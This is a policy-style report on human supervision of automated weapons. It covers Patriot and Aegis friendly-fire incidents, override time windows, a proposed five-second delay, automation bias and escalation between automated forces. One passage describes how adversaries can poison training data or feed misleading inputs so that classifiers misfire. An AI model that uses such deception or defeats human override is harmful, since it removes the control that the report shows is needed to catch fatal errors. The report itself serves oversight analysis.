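The harm from a wrong engagement changes along with the odds. Before a war, a wrong engagement could start the fighting, whereas during one it adds less to the damage. A rule that engineers tuned for war therefore engages too readily in a crisis, both because the odds are different and because a mistake could do more harm.

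Even in a war, most contacts may be harmless. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war Patriot units were in.

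According to Hawley's 2007 study for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two killed three aircrew and destroyed a British Tornado, which Patriot had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars), and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

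Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. This error rate is rough, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several, but it is far lower than the classifier's in the table. Even so, 18% of the American engagements were against friendly aircraft.

The Tornado case also shows that a sensible rule limiting fire to certain classes of target can fail when the system misclassifies a target. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The system labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the rule allowed the battery to fire on it.

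The Army had some warning of both failures. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify targets, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training never covered it. The electronic system for telling friend from foe had also performed poorly in many exercises before it did so in Iraq.

### One error in many copies

Even a very low error rate produces mistakes if there are enough encounters. If the chance of a wrong engagement is 1 in 10,000 per encounter and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 10,000 encounters is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A hundred ships would reach 10,000 encounters after 100 each. The Defense Science Board made the same point about Iraq, where some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for even very unlikely failures to cause deaths.

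The assumption of independence is doubtful when every ship runs the same software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that this is a major difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that need human approval. Thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time, because people are idiosyncratic, but identical machines easily can, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line because of a fault that testing had not caught.

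Scharre's other concern is how much damage a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it. He compares weapons that might share the same faulty radar-seeking software. A pilot fires a HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The pilot can then decide not to fire another. An Israeli Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which gives it many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all.

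The damage before correction therefore depends on the rate of fire, the time until a human stops it, the ammunition and the number of copies. The frigate's rule allows no more than two interceptors per contact but sets no limit on the number of contacts. If the system misjudges a new contact every 5 seconds and the crew needs 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the ship makes six wrong engagements. If four other escorts have the same fault and meet similar traffic, the total could reach 30. (How quickly a supervisor can really step in is the subject of the next section.)

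Scharre assumes that autonomous weapons work properly under most conditions and allows that they may fail less often than people. He argues that a low error rate can still hide a small chance of many errors at once. Testing one machine for longer reduces that chance only if the tests include the condition that triggers the fault, and with complex software nobody can test every combination.

### Unfamiliar contacts and deliberate deception

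Something the designers never considered may trigger a fault. A fixed rule applies its old categories to a new kind of object, so a fast uncrewed boat with a tall mast might meet conditions that an engineer wrote for low-flying missiles. A trained classifier can fail in stranger ways. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks classified patterns that people see as static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A minimum confidence score, like the frigate's 0.95, would not have stopped these errors.

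An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. ARI lists several general methods, including corrupting the data a system learns from, giving it misleading inputs, jamming its sensors and exploiting its predictable behaviour. The opponent might want to hide a real attack or to make the ship fire at something harmless, which could use up interceptors or give the opponent a grievance.

Deception makes the error rates that engineers measure in tests unreliable. A 1% false-alarm rate comes from contacts that weren't trying to fool the system. An opponent who discovers what triggers those false alarms can cause them repeatedly, on every ship with the same software. A crew can also be fooled, but it may grow suspicious after the first time, while a machine under a fixed rule will respond the same way until someone changes the rule.

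### What the Vincennes's computers showed

The best-known wrong engagement by a highly automated warship took place on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Within weeks, Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported the first leaks that pointed to the crew, along with the suspicion, still common, that the ship's Aegis system had mistaken the airliner for a fighter.

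In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, that its sensor data were accurate and that it was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. The crew made that identification. An operator queried the contact's transponder and received a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, because the query's range setting did not follow the airliner automatically.

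As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly announced that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. His own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him. The captain, busy with the gunboats, had less than a minute to decide. Investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject data that don't fit.

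The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

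Later research suggests that the crew was not solely to blame. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis had matched the airliner to a track number from another American ship, USS *Sides*, and reassigned the airliner's original number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf. When the captain asked about the original number, someone correctly told him that the aircraft was descending, but that aircraft was the Navy jet. The ship's large displays also could not show altitude in real time. Aegis's design therefore made it easier for the crew to mistake the airliner for a fighter, although the system itself did not identify it as one.

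Whether a delegated rule would have prevented the attack on Flight 655 depends on the conditions someone wrote into it long before the flight. The frigate's rule would have prevented it, because it requires a contact to fly above 250 metres per second and below 50 metres. The radar correctly measured the airliner at about 185 metres per second and about 4,000 metres. But a rule that allowed fire on any contact that was unidentified, closing and silent would have led to the same deaths, perhaps sooner.

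The captain's orders also reflected an earlier mistake in the other direction. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* failed to defend the ship, and an Iraqi aircraft hit it with missiles. The revised rules of engagement stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an opponent to shoot first. The attack made missing a threat seem worse, which lowered the threshold for firing for everyone who sailed there afterwards.

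### Friendly jets over the Red Sea and Kuwait

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also uses Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later, a second narrowly missed another. The ship had also targeted a third jet. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

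Humans aboard USS Gettysburg made the decision to fire, using inaccurate information about the aircraft around them. The ship's observers thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the friend-or-foe system was failing. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know about the second fault. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology but placed most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they considered wrong given all the information available to him.

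Another cause was a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the carrier group, according to the U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the group whose aircraft it was supposed to recognise.

The case offers some support for Scharre's argument about copies. A naval officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe software problem was "across the board", and another said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the same campaign, yet the published account describes only one crew shooting down a friendly jet. Crews may have compensated for the fault in different ways, but this is weak evidence because the other ships may never have met the same combination of failures.

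A larger incident followed during the war with Iran, when Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March 2026, US time, according to a US Central Command statement quoted in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three losses as friendly fire. No final inquiry report appears to be public as of early October, so it is too early to blame either automation or a human decision.

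If Ukrainian investigators are right, the drone attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station is probably the closest recent case to a machine making a wrong choice on its own. However, the attackers may have been satisfied with the result, in which case they would not consider it an error.

### Whether people would do better

People sometimes fire on the wrong target even when no enemy is present. During a NATO exercise in 1992, the American carrier USS *Saratoga* mistakenly launched two missiles at the Turkish warship *Muavenet*, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*. They hit its bridge 17 seconds later, killing five people, including the commanding officer. Machines don't get tired or frightened, and on the *Vincennes* it was a person, not the software, who wrongly reported that a climbing aircraft was descending. In familiar conditions, a well-tested rule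 could plausibly make fewer mistakes than a stressed crew.

The shootdown cases can't settle the comparison. Inquiries investigate failures, so they contain little information about how many harmless aircraft crews correctly left alone, and without that number no one can calculate a human error rate. The most heavily automated case, Patriot in 2003, also involved human operators whom the Army had trained to trust the system. Afterwards, both the Defense Science Board and Hawley wanted operators to have more control.

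The *Vincennes* case also weakens the claim that human diversity protects against repeated errors. Three other people on watch supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, perhaps because they had heard him say so. The captain of the *Sides* correctly concluded from his own radar that it was an airliner, but he did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information.

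### Rate, severity or repetition

A lower error rate is better if everything else stays the same, but copying one system across a fleet also changes how the errors are distributed. Suppose ten ships each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a wrong engagement on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one ship errs is about 1 in 1,000, and almost certainly only one will. If a shared fault makes all ten err together, the average number of wrong engagements is the same, but the chance of any error falls to 1 in 10,000 and each failure produces ten wrong engagements.

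Which fleet is safer depends on how harm grows with the number of wrong engagements. If ten are exactly ten times as bad as one, the two fleets are equally dangerous and only the error rate matters. If the first wrong engagement does all the political damage, the fleet with the shared fault is ten times safer, because its errors fall on fewer days. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrong engagements, that fleet is ten times more dangerous. Human crews with independent errors could then make mistakes almost ten times as often before they caused as much expected harm as the fleet with the shared fault.

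Few conflicts have begun without a decision by policymakers, which suggests that governments can usually keep a single mistake from starting a war. Repeated mistakes are therefore the greater worry in most crises, although this may not hold when two navies are on the edge of war. Severity also matters, because shooting down one airliner could be worse than shooting down several drones. If the frigate shoots down one drone, its government can explain the error and switch off the rule, but if five escorts shoot down crewed aircraft within the same minute, the other government may reasonably take it for a planned attack.

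## How much time a human supervisor needs to intervene

A faulty system does damage until somebody stops it, which takes time. Suppose the frigate's combat system announces "missile, firing in ten seconds", giving the officer on watch a 10-second override window. The officer must notice the announcement, understand what the contact is, anticipate what it will do next, decide whether to stop the shot, and press the right control. If these steps take 1, 3, 3, 2 and 1 seconds (assumptions, like all the frigate's numbers), stopping the shot takes the full 10 seconds. A second contact or a question from the captain would make the officer too late.

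Noticing, understanding and anticipating correspond to the three levels of situation awareness in a widely used model by the engineer Mica Endsley, who calls them perception, comprehension and projection. On the frigate, perception is seeing a new track on the screen. Comprehension is realising that the track began near an airfield that patrol aircraft use every morning, and projection is expecting the aircraft to turn away before it gets close.

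### What happens when drivers take back control

Little research has measured how quickly people can overrule a weapon, so the debate relies on studies of automated cars. In a typical study, a simulated car drives itself while the driver does something else, until the driver has to take over.

Neville Stanton and Alexander Eriksson tested 26 people in a simulated driverless car at 70 miles per hour. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The engineers recommended designing for the whole range rather than the average. The same advice would apply to the frigate, where a response window that suits the typical officer is too short for a slower one.

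*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had practised, and when the alert was a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something else. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that these are average times, some individuals could be much slower, and the analysis did not cover how well people drove afterwards.

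Drivers can take the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a 2013 experiment in which drivers looked up after an average of 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about 3 seconds to scan the mirrors.

Recognising a hidden danger takes longer still. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), drivers had to look away from the road for more than a minute, then resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had never handed over control. Across the studies in the UK government's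 *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, response times range from 3 to 20 seconds.

The frigate's officer has some advantages over these drivers. The officer should already be watching the screen, has trained for the task, and only has to press a control rather than steer around an obstacle. But a driver can see that a lorry is in the road, while the officer sees only a symbol whose label may be wrong, and an opponent may be trying to deceive the ship. Braking is also usually safe, whereas stopping an interceptor could let a missile hit the ship. The officer therefore needs more evidence to intervene than a driver needs to brake.

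The exact times from the driving studies therefore don't apply to weapons, but the general pattern probably does: people can act before they understand, anticipating takes longer than perceiving, and some people need many times as long as others.

### Where three and seven seconds come from

ARI claims that people need at least about 3 seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about 7 seconds. One of its two sources is the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

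Researchers showed 34 licensed drivers animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the drivers placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each car was slower than their own, faster or moving at the same speed. The researchers then compared the maps with the traffic in the clips.

The benefit of extra time depended on what participants had to judge. They were not significantly more accurate about the number of cars after 20 seconds than after 7. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at about 12 seconds, while their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20. Seven seconds is therefore a reasonable limit for counting cars but not for predicting where they will go. A combat display could reduce the extra time needed for prediction by showing each contact's speed.

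The 3-second figure is the overall minimum from a pilot study in which seven people watched traffic and pressed the space bar when they felt ready to take over safely. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient. But feeling ready may be a poor guide to performance, since participants in the main experiment who felt they had enough time were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. A follow-up analysis offers some better support for 3 seconds. Participants placed cars in the correct lane more accurately after 3 seconds than after 1, and did not improve further with longer clips.

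None of the clips lasted 5 seconds. Gains between 3 and 7 seconds were small on three of the four accuracy measures, with standardised effects of 0.11 for the number of cars, 0.16 for their positions and 0.26 for their speeds. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Only accuracy on the overall layout improved noticeably, with an effect of 0.56.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested perception and that participants made no driving decisions. The participants came from an engineering university and had no distracting task, so the results may underestimate how long people need. The researchers conclude that no general takeover time can be given because too much depends on the traffic. Even so, a later paper by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) summarizes the time visually distracted drivers need as about 7 seconds, while noting that the effect of a hazard was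 unknown.

### A five-second minimum

These figures are the basis for a rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to adopt, which would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the engagement. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay by ARI policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, gives the details. By default, the minimum would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and aircraft when time is not critical. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as vehicles' active protection systems and defences against rockets and mortar shells. Commanders could waive the delay for a mission if Congress was notified, and the armed services could require longer delays.

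The essay also suggests that waiting more than about 10 seconds could do real harm, but this rests on a misreading of Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). In that study, 24 volunteers played infantry soldiers in a simulation, with a handheld map that showed friendly troops as blue dots. When the dots were 10 seconds out of date, the volunteers shot at friends more often, while their success against enemies hardly changed. The experiment tested old information, not longer deliberation, and Bryant and Smith call their choice of 10 seconds "somewhat arbitrary". Their results do suggest that a pause before firing is useful only if the officer's display keeps updating.

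A 2015 driving study by Mok and colleagues, summarised by Lu and colleagues, provides better evidence for a delay. Few drivers who had 2 seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. This supports allowing more than 2 seconds, but it doesn't show that 5 is better than 4 or 8. The hidden-hazard study suggests that 5 seconds is too short when a person has to interpret the situation, and ARI itself puts 5 seconds at the lower end of the range in which human judgement is possible.

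The exemptions to the five-second minimum may matter more than its length. If the contact approaching the frigate is a fighter, the minimum applies, but if it is a missile, the ship may fire immediately. The machine's classification would therefore determine whether the officer gets time to check it. In ARI's main example, the Tornado shootdown of 2003, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds. Patriot had misclassified the jet as a missile, so the exemption would probably have applied. Congress could narrow the exemption to contacts that no crewed aircraft could resemble. The frigate would then have to wait before firing at the slower missile, which leaves it 64 seconds to decide, but could still fire immediately at the faster one.

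The proposal also needs to specify what happens if the officer has done nothing after five seconds. The officer is on the loop if the system then fires, and in the loop if it keeps waiting. ARI calls its idea a "human in the loop" delay, which suggests that a human must approve each engagement, but a law that required only a five-second delay would allow either arrangement.

### Extra seconds and a trusting supervisor

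Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. ARI cites research by the engineer Mary Cummings and others to argue that this bias grows as people have less time to decide. A delay could therefore help by giving the officer a chance to check the machine, but it would not give the officer a reason to check.

The chance of stopping a wrong engagement is the chance that the officer checks it, multiplied by the chance that a check reveals the error in time. Suppose the officer checks one recommendation in ten, and a longer window raises the chance that a check reveals an error in time from 50% to 90%. The officer would then stop 9% of wrong engagements instead of 5%. If the officer also checked half of the recommendations, this would rise to 45%.

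Even a diligent officer can gradually come to check the system only rarely. If the system is right 999 times out of 1,000, nearly every check takes time and only confirms the system's output. The officer may also remember that hesitating can lose the ship.

Bryant and Smith provide some indirect evidence that people find it hard to discount a machine's information. In one round of the experiment, they warned volunteers about the 10-second lag, but the volunteers shot at friends about as often as in the round without a warning. This may not be automation bias, because the volunteers may have distrusted the map without knowing how to correct for the lag.

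ARI agrees that time alone is not enough and also calls for training, a command culture that encourages scrutiny, and displays that show the basis for a recommendation. The frigate's display could show the contact's height over the past minute and the civil flights due in the area. A display that shows only "missile, 0.95" gives the officer nothing to check the machine's conclusion against.

### What the wait costs

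Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that fire at machine speed. But it notes that Aegis and Patriot already leave their supervisors a few seconds, so the change might be smaller than it sounds.

Against the slower missile, the frigate could wait five seconds before firing its first interceptor and still have time for five successive shots, the same number as without the delay. If the law required a new pause before every shot, it would have time for only three. Against the faster missile, either a single pause or repeated pauses would reduce the number of shots from two to one.

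In a duel between ships, an opponent that fires first gains a decisive advantage only if its missile arrives before the frigate is allowed to fire. With a five-second delay, the opponent would have to be within 1.5 kilometres for a missile flying at 300 metres per second, or 4.5 kilometres at 900. At longer ranges, the frigate could fire before the missile arrived. But delays add up when each decision depends on the result of the previous one, so after ten such decisions the frigate would be 50 seconds behind.

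### Shots before the stop

A system that fires every 2 seconds acts five times before a supervisor who needs 10 seconds can stop it. If the system announces each shot in advance and then waits, fewer shots get through:

shots before the stop = (supervisor's time − waiting time) / seconds between shots, rounded up, with a minimum of zero

The table assumes one shot every 2 seconds and a supervisor who starts to react at the first announcement.

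| Time the supervisor needs | Shots with no wait | Shots with a 5-second wait | Shots with a 10-second wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 s | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 s | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 s | 10 | 8 | 5 |

A five-second wait prevents every wrong shot if the supervisor is fast, but makes little difference if the supervisor needs 20 seconds. These numbers are also optimistic because the first announcement may look reasonable. If the supervisor becomes suspicious only at the third announcement, four seconds later, the system fires two more wrong shots whenever the wait is too short to prevent them all.

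Real interventions can take much longer. In the nearly five minutes before the ceasefire order on the *Gettysburg*, a system firing every 2 seconds could have fired almost 150 times, if it had enough interceptors.

### Stopping a shot, a ship or a force

The easiest intervention is to cancel one engagement, because the officer only has to doubt one contact and the ship stays protected against the others. But cancelling doesn't correct the fault that caused the engagement, so the system may make the same mistake with the next contact.

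Switching off the delegated rule for the whole ship would prevent further mistakes, but the officer must first conclude that the system is unreliable, perhaps while real missiles are approaching. The officer must also know exactly what each control does. After the Tornado incident, the Army told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. ARI recounts how the second friendly-fire loss then happened because a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, without knowing or remembering that this would make the system fire automatically.

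To stop a whole force, someone must recognise that several ships have the same fault, have the authority to order a halt, and get the order to every crew. Suppose five escorts each fire every 2 seconds. If all five crews stop their own systems within 10 seconds, the force fires 25 times. If only the frigate's crew does so and the other four ships keep firing until a general order takes effect after 60 seconds, the force fires 125 times. The frigate's officer may react equally quickly in both cases but still have almost no control over the force.

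Giving each crew the authority to stop its own ship's system is valuable, but it works only if the crew can recognise the fault for itself. Even if five ships each have a human on the loop, there may be no one supervising what the ships do together.

### When supervision gives real control

Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer who receives a recommendation to attack, with a confidence score of 94%. She has time to read the score but not to ask what could be wrong with it. She approves the strike, and the system records that a human authorised it, even though she had no practical way to judge it.

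Devitt argues that training can speed up instinctive responses, including ethical ones, but not slow, deliberate reasoning. If an engagement is too fast for that reasoning, the commander has to exercise human judgement when writing and activating the rule. An officer watching the screen may still catch an obvious fault, but is not really deciding on each engagement.

On-the-loop supervision gives real control when the override window is longer than even a slow supervisor needs, the supervisor has information to check the machine against, and the stop control takes effect before too many shots are fired. The frigate could meet these conditions against one slow contact, but not against eight fast missiles, where the officer has less than 2 seconds for each.

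A captain can test whether a crew has enough time to intervene by mixing wrong recommendations in with correct ones during exercises and counting how many of the wrong ones the crew stops in time. The captain should also count how often the crew stops a correct engagement, since an officer who cancelled everything would stop every wrong one. If the crew stops only 9 out of 100 wrong engagements, the captain should plan as though the system had no supervisor, even if the log contains an approval for every shot.

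## How two automated forces can intensify a fight

So far, only the frigate has had a machine that fires by itself, but the other navy's patrol ship could have one too. Suppose its commander has authorized the system to fire on any ship that attacks the patrol ship or its aircraft. The frigate's captain, who had allowed only interceptors, now adds a similar rule. The frigate then shoots down the patrol ship's surveillance drone. The patrol ship's system fires on the frigate because its rule counts the shootdown as a hostile act. That fire is a new hostile act under the frigate's rule, so the frigate fires back.

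Engineers call this a feedback loop, because each system's output becomes the other's input. Even if a commander approved every shot in advance, the fight can still become more intense than either commander wanted.

### A simple model of the loop

Let k stand for reaction strength, where 1 is a reply in kind. If k stays the same throughout, the intensity after n responses is:

intensity = starting intensity × k^n

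The number of responses before humans can step in is the time they need to do so divided by the time each response takes. If humans need 60 seconds and each response takes 2 seconds, 30 responses occur before they can step in. The table compares this fight with a slower one in which each response takes 10 seconds, with both starting at an intensity of 1.

| Reaction strength (k) | After 60 s, one response every 2 s | After 60 s, one response every 10 s |
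|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 237 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | about 192,000 | 11 |

At any speed, the fight grows if the reaction strength, k, is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. When it grows, a faster fight grows more before anyone can act. At k = 1.2, the fast fight grows 237-fold in the minute the slow one takes to triple.

Speed isn't harmful in itself, though. At k = 0.8, the fight falls below a tenth of its starting intensity after 11 responses, which takes 22 seconds in the fast version and almost two minutes in the slow one.

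The model is only an illustration. No one has measured k for real forces, and it probably changes during a fight, as ships run out of missiles or one side crosses a line the other cares about. The figure of 237 shouldn't be taken literally either, because on the frigate staff's scale, where the loss of a drone rates 1 and a missile attack on a ship rates 5, it would mean about 47 missile attacks at once.

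A machine is also limited to the weapons its rule permits. If a missile attack is the heaviest response allowed, the fight at k = 1.2 reaches that level on the ninth response, after 18 seconds. If officers stepped in after a minute, the two ships would already have been attacking each other with missiles for 42 seconds.

### Two cautious rules that are unstable together

The two sides can have different reaction strengths. If the frigate's is 0.9 and the patrol ship's is 1.3, each pair of responses multiplies the intensity of the fight by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. After 15 pairs, the fight is more than ten times as intense as it was at the start, even though the frigate always answered with less than it received. The fight would die away only if the frigate's reaction strength were below about 0.77.

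A fight can intensify even when both rules pass a test for restraint. Suppose each navy's engineers require replies in kind, so that k is exactly 1 on their own scale, but each navy rates damage to its own side 20% higher than the attacker does. The frigate does damage that its own staff rate at 1. The other navy rates it at 1.2 and replies at 1.2, which the frigate's staff rate at 1.44. The intensity grows by a factor of 1.2 with each response, although each team of engineers can show that its system never overreacts on its own scale.

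An ordinary trial wouldn't reveal how two automated forces can intensify a fight, because a target drone on a test range doesn't fire back under its own rules. To test the interaction, engineers would need the opponent's software, which is secret. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, conclude that armed forces can't test such interactions or train for them beforehand.

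Their civilian example is an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon. In 2011, two sellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other until the book was listed at $23.7 million. Prices can rise this way even when one seller always undercuts the other. If the first charges 1% less than the second, and the second charges 25% more than the first, the price rises by about 24% each round. Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually noticed the price.

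### The flash war argument

Stock markets have had faster and costlier failures of this kind, called flash crashes, in which trading algorithms drive prices down sharply within minutes. In a 2018 Foreign Policy article, Paul Scharre warns of a military equivalent, a "flash war", in which accidents between fast machines cause a conflict to escalate out of control.

The warning rests on an older theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which Scharre draws on in his study of operational risk. In a complex system whose parts are tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next, leaving people little time to react. Such accidents may be rare, but they are inevitable over a long enough period.

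The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Within 13 seconds of the first fault, several automatic safety devices and the human operators had reacted, but none had dealt with the cause. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. In hindsight, some of their actions in the meantime were mistakes.

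By that standard, the model's 60 seconds may be too short. At one response every 2 seconds, eight minutes allows 240 responses. The plant's operators also had to understand only their own machinery, whereas an officer on the frigate would have to work out what two opposing systems were doing to each other.

Altmann and Sauer apply the argument to swarms of armed drones that face each other at close range during a political crisis. Each swarm's software must react to signs of an attack within a split second, or risk losing the swarm before it can fight. They suggest that a false sign, such as sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, or a malfunction, could therefore start an exchange of fire. This could turn the crisis into a war or, if a war has already begun, make it more violent.

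They contrast this with the false alarms of the Cold War, when sunlight reflecting off clouds and a misplaced training tape produced warnings of nuclear attack. People checked and found the errors, which they had time to do because a ballistic missile would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes a related case in "When Speed Kills" (2019). According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which introduces a talk on the subject, he looks at two features of autonomous weapons: faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. In the model, faster operations shorten the time per response, and weaker control lengthens the time before humans can step in. Both allow more responses, but neither makes k larger than 1, so a flash war also requires the two sides' rules to amplify each other.

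### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash that inspired the comparison and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The details below come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

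Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company set an algorithm to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size had taken more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that also factored in price and time.

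The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much. They soon began selling too, often to each other, which raised the trading volume. The first algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, a 9% target means selling 9,000 in the next. If the volume doubles because the same contracts are changing hands twice, the number to sell also doubles, even though there are no new buyers.

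In one stretch of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by 1.7% in that time, and by more than 5% over four and a half minutes. Then a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check why. Pausing is sensible for one firm, but so many did it at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had been a few minutes earlier, some for a penny a share and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled those trades after the market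 closed.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual E-mini transactions from that day and the three days before. The high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. The firms acting as intermediaries, fast and slow together, never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The fast traders' algorithms apparently didn't malfunction, but their usual trading was no longer harmless in that day's conditions.

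Blaming one algorithm would be too simple. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 contracts sold by all sellers of its type. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says there was "no one culprit". Researchers still dispute details of the sale, such as how aggressively the algorithm priced its orders.

### What markets have that navies lack

The exchange could halt the E-mini because every buyer and seller traded through its computers. Altmann and Sauer argue that international politics has no such authority to enforce shared rules on both sides. They credit the rescue in 2010 to circuit breakers that monitoring authorities had set up, but according to the official inquiry none of the market-wide circuit breakers went off that day. The five-second stop was the exchange's own. This detail doesn't hurt their argument, since two navies in a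 strait have neither kind. (Whether opponents could agree on something similar is a matter for the section on limits.)

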